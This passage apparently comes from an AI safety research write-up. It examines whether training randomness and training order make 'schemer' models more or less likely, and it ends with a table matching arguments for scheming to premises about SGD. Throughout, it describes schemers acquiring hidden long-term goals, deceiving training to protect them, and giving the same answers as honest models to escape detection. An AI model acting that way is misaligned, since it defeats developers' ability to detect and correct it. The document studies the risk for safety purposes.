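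Carlsmith points out that this evidence mixes up separate questions: whether a different seed changes the result, whether a slightly different training setup does, and whether SGD is limited by having to build a model in a certain order. The last question is the one that separates path arguments from arguments about finished models.

Comparing runs with different seeds doesn't answer that last question, whether the runs agree or differ. If random sampling gave one function 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, two independent draws would disagree 48% of the time, even though no path was involved. When runs agree, they might all have passed through the same stages and ended in a place that a direct jump would have avoided. The BERT results are therefore compatible with the sampling account, and grokking could still occur if that account were false.

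Mingard and colleagues ran a better test, comparing how often training reaches each function with how often random sampling does. Carlsmith regards their result as weak evidence that building a model step by step doesn't matter much. But the result covers simple classification tasks, where training may involve few stages.

Another good test is to change the order of training while keeping the final task the same. Sun and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language comes close. In that experiment, rewarding only complete solutions failed unless the model had first been trained with partial credit. Scheming could depend on order in a similar way if a long-term goal has to form before the model understands training.

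The random seed can also change how a network works internally without changing its answers, as with the frequencies that networks use for modular addition. Adnan and colleagues found differences between image classifiers that do affect their behaviour, and Li and colleagues traced token biases to initialization, but neither finding is evidence about goals.

What a probability of scheming means in practice depends on how much the random seed affects the outcome. Suppose we think there is a 25% chance that a training method produces a schemer. If each run has an independent 25% chance, ten runs with different seeds will include at least one schemer 94% of the time, and developers could look for disagreements among the ten models. If all runs end the same way, there is a 25% chance that all ten models are schemers, and comparing them would reveal nothing. Even in the first case, the schemers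 would try to give the same answers as the other models, so developers would have to compare the models' internal features or create situations in which a schemer thinks it can safely act.

### Which arguments need which premises?

In the table, "selection" refers to subnetworks, "sampling" to functions and "construction" to features. The last three columns show whether each account, if true, would supply the premise the argument needs.

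| Argument about goals | Premise about training | Selection | Sampling | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict counting: most high-reward goals lead to scheming, so expect a schemer | SGD is equally likely to reach each goal | No | No, it gives functions very different weights | No |
| Hazy counting: there are many ways to become a schemer, so take the risk seriously | We know of no strong bias against schemers | Leaves it open | Leaves it open until someone can measure the weights | Leaves it open |
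| Simplicity: schemers can have simpler goals | Training favours simple solutions, whatever the path | No | In part: it favours simple functions, but nobody knows whether schemers compute them | No |
| Speed: schemers waste effort on extra reasoning, so expect something else | Training penalizes extra computation | No | Only if the prior favours fast solutions | Only if the extra reasoning lowers reward |
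| Early long-term goal: the model acquires one by chance, then schemes to protect it | A goal that forms along the way can last | Only if the goal was among the initial candidates | No, the path has no lasting effect | Yes, though it doesn't show that such a goal will form |
| Nearest high-reward goal: scheming is the easiest way to improve an imperfect model | Small changes that each raise reward can lead to scheming | No | No | In part: training works by small changes, but nobody has shown that they lead there |
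| Demski's argument: a deceptive candidate is present from the start | SGD can strengthen a deceptive agent in the random network | Only if all candidates affect the output from the start | No | No |
| Persona selection: post-training picks a character, which could be a schemer | The model already has characters when post-training begins | No, random weights contain no such characters | No, unless the prior comes from the pretrained model | Yes, if pretraining builds them |
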